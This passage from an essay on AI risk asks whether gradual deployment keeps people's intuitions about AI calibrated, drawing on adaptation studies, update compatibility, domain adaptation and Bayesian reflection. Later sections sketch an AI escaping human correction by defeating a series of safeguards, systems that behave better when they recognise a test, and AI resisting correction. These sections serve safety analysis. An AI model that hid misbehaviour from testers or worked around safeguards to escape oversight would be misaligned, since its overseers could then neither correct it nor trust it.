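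But people may adjust their idea of normal much faster for AI than for weather. People keep feeling the weather, as the persistent gloom in their posts showed, while an office worker who uses a chatbot for letters may feel no discomfort as its other abilities grow. The danger that the Moorean dismisses also hasn't happened yet, so researchers can't measure whether it still hurts people after they stop talking about it. The climate studies show that human reactions can fade without adaptation, and that presentation affects how serious a trend looks. But researchers can't use them to estimate how quickly people adjust to AI, which requires evidence from people's reactions to AI itself.

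### Rising standards for intelligence

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people have raised the standard that machines must meet. For decades people treated chess as a test of thinking, but it mattered much less to the debate after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Since 1950 the main benchmark had been Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if judges who exchange text with it can't reliably tell it from a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 clearly passed it in 2025, and the news drew little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people reclassify it as merely mechanical.

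This looks like a shifting baseline. A person who redefines "real intelligence" after every AI success can keep feeling that machines are as far from it as ever. Models could then improve a great deal while superhuman AI still seems absurd to that person.

But people can also raise the standard because they have learned something. Deep Blue played chess superbly and could do nothing else, which was strong evidence that chess doesn't require general intelligence. People who had expected a chess champion to be able to hold a conversation were mistaken, and it made sense for them to stop using chess as the test. The *Scientific American* article similarly argues that people's understanding of intelligence has grown along with the machines' abilities.

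Asking people to commit themselves in advance would help to distinguish learning from getting used to AI. Someone who says what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, and what they would conclude if it did, can later find out that they were wrong. The commenter who proposed a board-game test for his view of AI, and then doubted that he would give the result much weight, had not committed himself to changing his mind. Microsoft and OpenAI have a stronger reason to settle what counts as AGI, because the terms of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI has reached it. Under an agreement they revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim that it has, but the experts will still have to choose a standard.

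Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long report on the risk of AI catastrophe, writes in his 2023 essay *predictable updating about ai risk* that "at the least, we get used to stuff fast." He notes that people sometimes react surprisingly little to a milestone they had expected to frighten them. They had imagined it in a strange, futuristic world, but when it comes they are in the same apartment, wearing the same socks, and their backs still hurt. They conclude that it can't be the frightening thing they had in mind.

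Carlsmith himself, by contrast, became more worried after seeing the models of early 2023, even though he had expected language models to improve quickly. He regards this kind of predictable change of mind as a mistake in his earlier judgment. He also allows that some milestones are less significant than people expected, and that some people were too scared to begin with. His remark about people getting used to things is plausible, but he doesn't offer a measurement.

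### Confidence that grows without accuracy

Researchers rarely measure both how people feel about AI and how well they judge it. One small study that did, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), surveyed students and academic staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. By the third survey, 96% of respondents used AI daily, up from 52%. Their average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale, while their rating of how safely it handled data fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

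Each survey included the same four math problems, which people could use ChatGPT to solve. The hardest was to maximize profit within given constraints. The share of those asked who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% in the first survey to 94% in the third, while the share of correct answers went from 50% to 48%. People had become much surer without becoming more accurate, which would be a failure to learn under the test of predictions.

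Participants also seemed to sense part of the problem. They grew more confident in particular answers, but the share who said they could check answers to difficult problems in general fell from 86% to 68%.

Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three surveys, and they were not all the same people. Hümmer and colleagues recruited whoever volunteered, had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. They asked only people who had used ChatGPT how confident they were in a solution, so the figures for confidence and accuracy may cover different people. The change could also reflect differences in who answered each survey. The study shows how someone could test premise 5, but it's far too small to estimate how often the premise fails.

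### When people are right to relax

Becoming less alarmed about AI is not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI later called its caution over GPT-2 excessive, though the policy researcher who helped plan that release disagrees. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted, while companion chatbots and the harm from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. Anyone who had expected election chaos was right to worry less about it, and had good reason to pay more attention to companion chatbots.

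How much calmer people should feel after a series of safe AI releases depends on what they feared. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new model has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster and that it has a 1% chance. After five releases without a disaster, they should put the probability of the 20% view at about 26%, so they have good reason to relax. But if they fear that AI will be safe until it becomes far more capable than people, they would expect those five releases to be safe anyway, so the releases give them almost no evidence about that fear. People who feel calmer about AI in general may not notice which of their fears the evidence has given them reason to reduce.

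Experience with AI can correct enthusiasm as well as fear. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. They sorted the employees by attitude into 35 sceptics, 70 cautiously positive people and 19 champions. After the trial, 40% of the sceptics had become cautiously positive and 68% of the champions had become less enthusiastic. The average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5, while trust hardly changed.

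Defenders of the gradual-arrival reply can point to these results as an example of people moving from both extremes towards a more realistic view. Some of the movement would probably have happened anyway, because chance contributes to extreme answers, and people who give them in one survey tend to give more moderate ones in the next. But this effect can't easily explain the fall in the overall average, and it is reasonable to think that employees found Copilot less useful than they had hoped. Shoghli and colleagues didn't measure how much Copilot helped anyone, so we can't tell whether the later ratings were more accurate.

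Better evidence of learning is that some concerns eased while others grew. After the trial, the employees worried less about accuracy and privacy but more about jobs and skills. In the German surveys, people came to trust AI's reliability more and its handling of data less. If exposure simply dulled people's reactions, all their worries should have faded. News stories could also have caused some of these changes, but repetition alone would not explain the mixed pattern.

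Larger studies don't show people generally growing calmer about AI either. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Trust in generative AI modestly outweighed distrust, but the two stayed nearly balanced over time, with shifts around major model releases. People who post about AI are likely to care about it more than most. According to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people who don't use AI trust its results least, and familiarity goes with greater trust, although concern about AI has a larger effect. A survey at one point in time can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it use it more.

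Carlsmith thinks that if his future self meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening, his present self should treat that as evidence of having missed something. That is fair if his future self has learned something. If he has only grown used to AI, his calm is not evidence that AI is safe, just as a family sleeping well beside a railway is not evidence that trains are safe.

### Reactions to GPT-5

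People can also react too strongly to a single release. In a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. They suspected that disappointment with the model had made some readers more sympathetic to their view, which they found strange. They argue that if one product update was enough to change people's minds about where AI is heading, those people can't have had much evidence for their earlier views. They had criticised a similar swing in opinion about whether larger models would keep improving, which they thought rested on almost no new information.

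They had little to gain from the complaint, since the swing was in their favour. Their thesis is about how slowly AI spreads through society, not how fast it improves, so they also say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. Readers who reject the thesis can still accept their point about the evidence.

One release should usually change a person's estimate only a little. As a rough example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is about to stall. They think a disappointing release is 40% likely if a stall is coming and 30% likely if not, because companies sometimes release disappointing products even when progress is fast. After one such release, they should raise their estimate from 20% to 25%. Someone who jumps to 60% is treating the release as much stronger evidence than it is.

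GPT-5 was even less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that OpenAI designed it partly to be easier to use, so it chose automatically between quick answers and slower reasoning. Hardly anyone had been using the reasoning models, almost a year after the first came out, and GPT-5 greatly increased their use. Altman had sometimes said that usability was the aim, but the publicity led people to expect a leap. On METR's measure, GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.8 times that of o3, an ordinary step for a new model. People who took GPT-5 as a sign that AI was stalling were mostly reacting to the gap between the model and its publicity.

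## Whether good judgment about one model carries over to the next

Even someone who drew the right lesson from GPT-5 learned about a model that OpenAI would soon replace. Such lessons are worth having only if premise 6 is true, meaning that good judgment about one generation is nearly right about the next. If premise 6 is false, people start again with every release, and living through ten generations prepares them for the eleventh no better than living through one.

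### A chain of small steps

The gradual-arrival reply has the form of a mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. For AI, the argument would run like this:

1. People's judgment is reliable about the first generation of AI they use.
2. Whenever their judgment is reliable about one generation, it is also reliable about the next.
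3. Therefore their judgment is reliable about every generation, including superhuman AI.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines. But reliability comes in degrees, and line 2 is believable only if "reliable" allows for a slight loss each time. Those losses can add up, just as removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

Suppose a person's working beliefs about AI, such as "it gets page references wrong" or "it can't plan a week's work", are all true at first. If each new generation leaves 95% of the true ones true and nothing corrects the rest, about 60% are still true after ten generations (0.95^10) and 36% after twenty. People could easily miss the decline, because only one in 20 of the remaining true beliefs fails at each step. If each generation left 99% true, about 90% would survive ten generations. Gradual deployment therefore keeps intuition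 calibrated over many generations only if each one makes very few beliefs false or something corrects the beliefs that fail.

As in the earlier toy calculation, good feedback stops the losses from piling up. Suppose that after each release people find and correct a fraction *f* of their false beliefs. Their reliability then settles at

*f*/(1 − 0.95(1 − *f*)),

however many generations go by. If they correct half of their false beliefs each time, it settles at 95%. If they correct a fifth, it settles at 83%, and if they correct a twentieth, at 51%.

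By the same calculation, long experience with AI adds little. Someone who began with no true beliefs and corrected half of the false ones after each release would have 93% true beliefs after five generations, nearly as many as someone who had followed AI for fifty. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on recent corrections. Where people get no corrections, as on the question of whether they could control a far stronger system, they can only carry their beliefs from one model to the next, and the losses compound.

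### Updates that move the mistakes

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies a small version of premise 6, in which an AI is updated while somebody is relying on it. The paper borrows the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes a new version that older programs still work with. An update to an AI is locally compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, which makes it compatible with every user. Few updates meet that standard, so the paper also defines a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version still gets right.

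Their example is a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees 1,000 patients, relies on the AI for the elderly ones and judges the rest perfectly herself. The old version made 50 mistakes, but she caught them all because they were on younger patients. The new version makes only 20, but she accepts them all because they are on elderly patients.

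To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or pay for the correct answer and earn nothing on that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its verdict would break even on average. Players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Each player judged 150 objects, and halfway through, some got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time.

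Players did better with the improved Marvin when it made no new kinds of mistake. When it made mistakes in new places, they did worse than players who had kept the old 80% version, until they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

The payments explain why moving the mistakes hurt so much. A player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents per object on average. If the new Marvin's mistakes all fell on objects where she had learned to trust Marvin, and she didn't change her habits, she would earn 0.2 cents, a loss of 3 cents. If the update were compatible, she would still earn 3.2 cents without learning anything new, and 3.4 cents once she learned where Marvin had improved, a gain of only 0.2 cents.

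That asymmetry is a feature of the game, and it doesn't support the gradual-arrival reply, which depends on a different kind of belief. Compatibility protects beliefs about what an AI can do, but not beliefs about what it can't do, because an AI improves by making some of those false. Even a perfectly compatible series of updates would leave a careful user with more and more outdated beliefs of the form "it could never manage that". The Moorean's belief that AI could never escape human control has that form.

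Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained simple programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, and then trained new ones on 5,000. The new programs were more accurate overall, but they got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. These figures shouldn't be used in the induction above, because a 25-fold increase in data is a large step and the programs were far simpler than a chatbot. The study does show that a more accurate program isn't necessarily compatible with the one it replaces. Developers can choose to make updates more compatible by penalising new mistakes during training, at first with little loss of accuracy.

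### Noticing what an update changed

People can relearn where a system fails only if they realise that it has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people used face-recognition software to try to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Each round used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021, and participants weren't told which. The newer model found 76% of the true matches, compared with 54% for the older one, and offered about 20 candidates on average instead of 378. After each round, people judged whether the software had changed since the previous round, and they were right 48.87% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Nearly every round used a different photograph, which made comparison harder, as it would be in everyday use.

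The participants did only slightly better with the better model, finding 63% of the available matches compared with 56% with the old one. They made false identifications about equally often with both. In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website knew that a new model was available and could switch between the two for two weeks. They formed conflicting theories about how each model worked. Some thought the old one gave more weight to hats, and one speculated that the new one could read text.

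Chatbot companies announce new models by name, so users usually know that something has changed, but it is harder for them to know what. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple computer game. After each round of corrections, the system proposed an updated agent. People tended to assume that it was an improvement, although the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

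When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched the old and new versions play the board they had just corrected recognised the decline only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched a board on which the two versions differed most. Such a demonstration raises *f* in the sum above. Companies could publish a similar demonstration with every model, such as a set of tasks on which it and its predecessor behave most differently. But Solomon and colleagues could pick a revealing board because they had a full set of boards and a known way to score play on each, whereas nobody has a scoring rule for how far people could correct a system more capable than they are.

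### Guessing from one answer to another

Users see only a small sample of what a model does and guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 kinds of task. People estimated how likely an AI was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. For most pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

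Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict these revisions, then used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the actual performance of eight language models. If people used an AI whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable model, matched expectations best. If they used it only when 99% sure it was right, because a mistake would be serious, GPT-4 came last, though the eight scores were close. People had more reason to trust GPT-4, so they would use it on more questions it couldn't answer. Llama 2, also among the eight, solved a problem about household saving and then got a basic sum wrong.

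The same paper shows that even a compatible update can leave users worse off. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its successor can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The successor is globally compatible because it is right wherever the old model was. But people who see it do multivariable calculus may assume it can do all mathematics, give it single-variable problems too, and get more wrong answers than before. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any pair of models in which one is right wherever the other is. Compatibility protects users who keep giving the new model the same kinds of problems as the old one, but an impressive new model encourages them to try others.

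The models behind these results are now outdated, and Vafa and colleagues noted that people's guesses might change as they came to understand AI better. An older experiment gives some reason to expect that. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how another player had done. Without feedback, people thought an AI would get three more answers right than they had, and another person only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from subject to subject than a person's would. With feedback after each set, their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, but after 16 sets they still rated the strong AI players about 0.6 points above equally good human players.

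*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that people carried their opinion of a single AI system from each task into the next. In the 240-person experiment on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, the AI's accuracy was fixed at 30%, 60% and 90% on the three tasks. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, before seeing its work on that task.

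Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants could not know that the AI's accuracies on those tasks were unrelated, and seeing a system do badly at one task gives a person some reason to be wary of it at another. Another result is a bigger problem for premise 6. Once the researchers controlled for people's opinions, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no difference to what they expected next. People carried over their impressions, including mistaken ones. If people likewise judge a new model by its predecessor's reputation, their errors will carry over as readily as their good judgment, although nobody in this experiment moved from one model to its successor.

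AI systems often fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, which could make it difficult to learn where they fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found this mismatch to be less of a problem than they expected. They showed 577 people an AI that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, with the failures on either the simplest or the most complicated ones. People then bid for the chance to use the AI, with a 50-cent prize for a successful diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. There was no statistically significant evidence that failures on simple diagrams lowered bids more than failures on complicated ones.

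Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a system with an odd pattern of abilities as long as the pattern is clear. Nobody is confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. But calculators have kept the same pattern for fifty years, while the pattern in AI can change every few months with a new model, and people then have to learn it again.

Both 2026 experiments used AI answers whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, so they tested people rather than any current model. To test premise 6 directly, researchers could ask people who know one chatbot well to list what they trust it to do and what they think it can't do, then check both lists against its successor before those people have used it. The share of judgments that still held would replace the invented 95%. I expect that share to be high for the first list and much lower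 for the second.

### Following a change without a teacher

The best hope for defenders of gradual deployment is that small steps might make up for missing feedback, and machine learning has a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a program is trained to classify portraits from old American high-school yearbooks, using photographs that people have labelled. Fashions and cameras change over the decades, and nobody labels the later photographs. If the program goes straight to the most recent ones, it may do badly.

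*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) examines a program that works through photographs in order of year. It labels each new batch itself, trains on those labels as if they were correct, and moves on to the next. If the photographs have changed only a little, most of its labels are right and the training adapts it to the new style, but after a large change too many are wrong and it mostly learns its own mistakes. Following the gradual change made programs more accurate on yearbook portraits, slowly rotating handwritten digits, and forest cover data, even though they received no correction after the first stage.

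The guarantee Kumar and colleagues could prove was much weaker than their results. Their upper limit on the program's final error grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a hypothetical case where the limit started at 1% and doubled at each step, it would exceed 100% after seven steps and no longer guarantee anything.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a far better one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error is at most

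ε₀ + *T*Δ + *T*/√*n* + 1/√(*nT*),

where ε₀ is the error at the start, *T* is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between one stage and the next, and *n* is the number of examples at each stage. The error now adds up instead of multiplying. Wang and colleagues also show that there is a best number of steps. With too few, the program sees too little data along the way, and with too many, the small errors from fitting each stage pile up.

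As an analogy for people and AI, the formula is encouraging because losses that add up are much easier to tolerate than losses that multiply. It is also discouraging because *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), a later account of the same theory, describes *T*Δ as the length of the whole path from start to end, and cutting a path into shorter steps doesn't make it shorter. The paper also ties the last term, the only part of the limit that extra steps improve, to the total amount of data the program has seen.

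Suppose people have a fixed amount of time to spend with AI, and companies divide it among twice as many releases. Each release gets half the time, so *T* doubles and *n* halves. The last term stays the same, and *T*/√*n* grows by a factor of about 2.8. On this measure, more frequent releases help only if people get more experience in total. This is only an upper limit, though, and programs that follow gradual change often do better in practice than their guarantees.

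In the formula, Δ depends on the distance between two stages, which Wang and colleagues measure by comparing the examples and their correct answers together. The winter road looks much the same just above and just below freezing, but stopping distances differ greatly, so the two conditions are far apart on this measure. Whether AI is arriving in small steps therefore depends on which question people are asking about it.

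### When a small change matters a great deal

Even in a continuous takeoff, smooth progress in ability can suddenly change something that depends on ability. Suppose an AI could escape human correction only by getting past ten safeguards, and that its chance of getting past each one rises steadily as it improves. If the safeguards fail independently, its chance of getting past all ten is about 0.1% when its chance against each is 50%, and about 35% when its chance against each is 90%.

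| Chance of passing each safeguard | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who notices only complete escapes would see almost none during the climb from 50% to 70%, and would reasonably conclude that the safeguards worked. An equal climb from 70% to 90% turns complete escapes from a rare event into one that happens a third of the time. Real safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, and a single flaw that defeated several at once would make the change even more abrupt.

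An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would see a steady trend and could warn others long before the first escape. The threshold seems sudden only to people who see just the final outcome, but that includes nearly everyone who judges what is plausible from daily use and the news.

Physicists met a threshold of this kind in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. If each splitting atom causes 0.98 others to split on average, a single one sets off a chain of about 50 and the reaction dies out. At 0.99 the chain is about 100 long. Above 1 it grows until something stops it. The team added material layer by layer, measured the neutrons each time, and predicted which layer would start a lasting reaction. They learned what would happen above the threshold entirely from work below it, and the gradual-arrival reply needs people to do the same with AI.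 But they knew from theory what to measure and what number to watch for, while a bystander who judged the pile by how it looked would have had no warning.

### Practice on weaker systems

Defenders of gradual development have a good reply to the worry about thresholds. AI that roughly matches skilled people at research, engineering and computer security will probably arrive before AI that people cannot control. If the period between them lasts a few years, the danger will become much more obvious to the public than it is now. Developers could catch misbehavior and test remedies while systems are still too weak to do lasting damage. They could also use trustworthy systems to do safety research or guard less trustworthy ones.

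How much this helps depends on whether AI starts trying to resist correction before or after it becomes able to succeed, and by how long. If the attempts come much earlier, people will see many of them fail and can learn from them. If AI becomes far more capable than people well before it has any tendency to resist, people can use its help to prepare for when it does. The bad case is when both happen at nearly the same time, which faster progress makes more likely. If the two points were four doublings of AI's time horizon apart, developers would have more than two years between them at METR's long-run estimate of 196 days per doubling, but less than one year at its recent estimate of 89 days.

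The opposing argument is that experience with weaker systems may not show people how dangerous ones would behave. An AI that could not get away with resisting has no reason to try, so a trustworthy system and one waiting for a better chance would behave alike. METR also warns that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so even a realistic test may not look like a real opportunity to the system.

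A test always differs somehow from the real thing, so if any difference made a test useless, we could never learn from one. Engineers test new lifts with sandbags, and the lifts go on to carry people safely. Critics therefore need to name a difference that matters, and theirs is that an AI system, unlike a sandbag, might behave better while it is being tested. If AI systems don't try to deceive their testers, experience with one generation should carry over to the next about as well as it does with other machines. The disagreement is largely about how likely such deception is, and a history of uneventful releases doesn't settle it.

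The other disagreement is about how much has to carry over. Suppose developers enter the dangerous period with three safety measures that worked on earlier systems, and each has a two-thirds chance of still working. If safety needs all three, the chance of success is 30%. If any one of them is enough, it is 96%. Optimists tend to picture several overlapping defences, any of which could catch a problem in time. Pessimists picture a single change that breaks all the defences at once, such as a system clever enough to see what they have in common. In that case the 96% figure is too high, because it assumes the defences fail independently.

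Developers can get some evidence about this by staging apparent chances to escape, making them steadily more tempting, and recording whether the system's behaviour changes. If it gets worse as the stakes rise, they can extrapolate the trend, much as Fermi's team did. If it stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the system could be safe or could have recognised every chance as fake. Someone who is confident because they have always been able to close the chat window has not run even this test, since none of the systems they closed could have stopped them.

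## Whether future experience can vouch for present intuition

Even if lessons carry over from one model to the next, the first six premises are about people who will live alongside superhuman AI. A Moorean who rejects an argument about it today is not yet one of them, so premise 7 has to make the calibration people reach later a reason to trust their intuition now.

### Two judgments about one machine

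Gradual deployment is meant to give people good judgment about the AI systems they are using. The Moorean reply is a judgment made now about a system nobody has built, and gradual deployment could make every later judgment reliable without improving this one. Similarly, a driver may be right in September that she will handle icy roads well in January, because by then she will have had months of practice. But she can't use that future skill in September to tell a friend whether a particular mountain pass will be safe in January.

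Premises 1 to 6 imply that experienced people will judge the danger well, but not what they will conclude, just as the owner of a field can't work out its area today from the fact that a surveyor will measure it accurately next week. A defender therefore can't support the Moorean's present intuition by predicting that experienced people will also find the danger far-fetched. A Moorean who is sure they will agree with him is just repeating that he finds the danger far-fetched.

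The reply also gives some reason to expect disagreement. Its defenders say that each generation of AI will correct people's intuitions. If those corrections will be large, today's intuitions contain large errors. If they will be small, today's intuitions are already good, but something other than gradual arrival must have made them good.

### Feelings that lag behind beliefs

Carlsmith's 2023 essay is mostly about corrections that people could have made earlier. He describes a common pattern in which a company releases a better model, people try it, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. That reaction is reasonable for anyone who didn't expect the model to be so good. Carlsmith had expected models this good, but his gut feeling still changed when he used one.

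Carlsmith gives an example about a different belief, that he is living in a computer simulation. In April 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the researchers' paper, he felt more inclined to believe he was in a simulation. But months earlier a friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had agreed without hesitation. Since he had already thought it very likely that he would see something like this, seeing it should hardly have changed his belief.

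When Carlsmith started working on AI risk, the arguments convinced him but did not frighten him, and he took the missing fear as a sign that they might be wrong. He now gives his lack of fear less weight. He compares people thinking about advanced AI to young men setting off for war, who may agree that the trenches will be terrible without feeling it until they arrive. He still thinks that people who don't feel or act as if they believe what they say should ask themselves why.

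He also made this mistake with numbers. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% (5/65) if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected that he would put the risk much higher than 8%. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

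### The average must stay put

Carlsmith's central example concerns a future model, which he calls GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be alarmingly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they go only by their gut, before seeing the model, they might say 10%. If they work through the two cases but still don't feel the first one, they might put the risk of catastrophe there at 20% instead of 50% and get 18% overall. Anyone who says 18% now and will say 50% on seeing the model could lose money by their own reckoning. Suppose they agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if the model proves alarmingly capable. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, and they expect to value it at $20, so the deal looks good. If the model does prove that capable,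 they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30. Carlsmith knows that nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the bet still shows that the two estimates are inconsistent.

A person's current confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels they might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each level is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* calls this a law of probability theory. People can still predict which way their confidence will probably move. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. A rise is four times as likely, but the fall would be four times as large, so the expected change is zero.

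The same rule limits how far confidence can rise. Suppose a person's confidence is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will later be at least *k* times as high. Even if it drops to zero in every other case, its average later value is at least *q* × *kp*. That average must equal *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*k*. For a Moorean who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the limits are:

| Later confidence in catastrophe | Highest chance the Moorean can give to reaching it |
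|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |

Many Mooreans would probably give higher chances than these if asked. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that their credence will rise to 20% over the next decade must already have a credence of at least 5%.

Smooth progress makes the limit tighter, because people can see each step coming. If the Moorean thinks it 80% likely that the next model will reach a certain level, seeing it do so can raise their confidence in the danger from 1% to at most 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). Ten such releases in a row could raise it to about 9%, but the Moorean should have given such a run only an 11% chance. So a person who expects AI to improve steadily, and also expects steady improvement to change their mind about the danger, is not calibrated now.

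The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 99.99% leaves one chance in 10,000 that things will go well. Lowering their estimate to 99% would multiply that chance by 100, so they can assign at most a 1% probability to ever becoming that hopeful.

At the other extreme, Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate can expect at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Thorstad later said even this estimate was too high, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.

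He may have a point about method. Carlsmith imagines a person who is asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato. They answer one in 10^50, then correct it to one in 10^40, and the questioner accuses them of changing their mind by a factor of ten billion without evidence. The complaint is silly because both numbers only meant "no". The limit applies to confidence that someone has thought about and would act on. A Moorean can escape it by admitting that their 1% only meant "I don't believe it", but then they can't weigh that 1% against two estimates of 90%, as the Moorean reply does.

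### When to expect more worry

People should usually expect new evidence to make them more confident in what they already believe. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the morning paper to make them surer. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over the years. Carlsmith regards steadily growing worry as a warning sign, and he wishes he had asked himself which way he expected his own view to move.

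There are exceptions, and he credits the researcher Katja Grace with a good one. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile down. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8% now. They should expect it to rise to 10% at the one-mile mark, where they will probably see no sign. They expect to survive, but they also expect to become more worried first.

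A Moorean could reasonably hold a view like this, expecting some alarm when very capable AI arrives and relief once nothing terrible happens. But the view allows their estimate of the risk to rise only from 8% to 10%. If their estimate reaches 50% at the one-mile mark, either they have learned something unexpected or their 8% was wrong. The view also assumes that the passengers can't hear how big the waterfall is until they are close.

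The rule that expected future confidence must equal present confidence also forbids counting every outcome in one's own favour. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with the account of Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Carlsmith objects to a position he once heard from someone worried about AI, who would accept experimental results as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. If bad behaviour in a test would raise someone's confidence that AI is dangerous, good behaviour must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if they think a dangerous system would hide what it was doing. A Moorean breaks the same rule by treating a weak new model as proof that AI has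 stalled and a strong one as just another small step.

### Deferring to a later self

Philosophers have asked more generally how much authority a person's later opinions should have over their present ones. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, Bas van Fraassen (1995) imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. If his own methods would lower the chance to below 20% by morning whatever data came in, something is wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen concludes from cases like this that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold.

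For someone with exact probabilities, this leads to the stricter rule known as the reflection principle:

P₀(*A* | P₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

P₀ is the person's confidence now and P₁ their confidence later. If they were to learn that they will later be 70% sure of *A*, they should be 70% sure of it now. If they don't know what they will later think, their present confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels they might later have, weighted by how likely each is. This rule resembles Carlsmith's but also covers changes of mind that don't come from evidence. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a person's possible later opinions could all have come from learning only if a general form of reflection links them to the present one. If a Moorean is at 1% and expects to be at 5% or higher in every future they can imagine, nothing they learn could explain the change.

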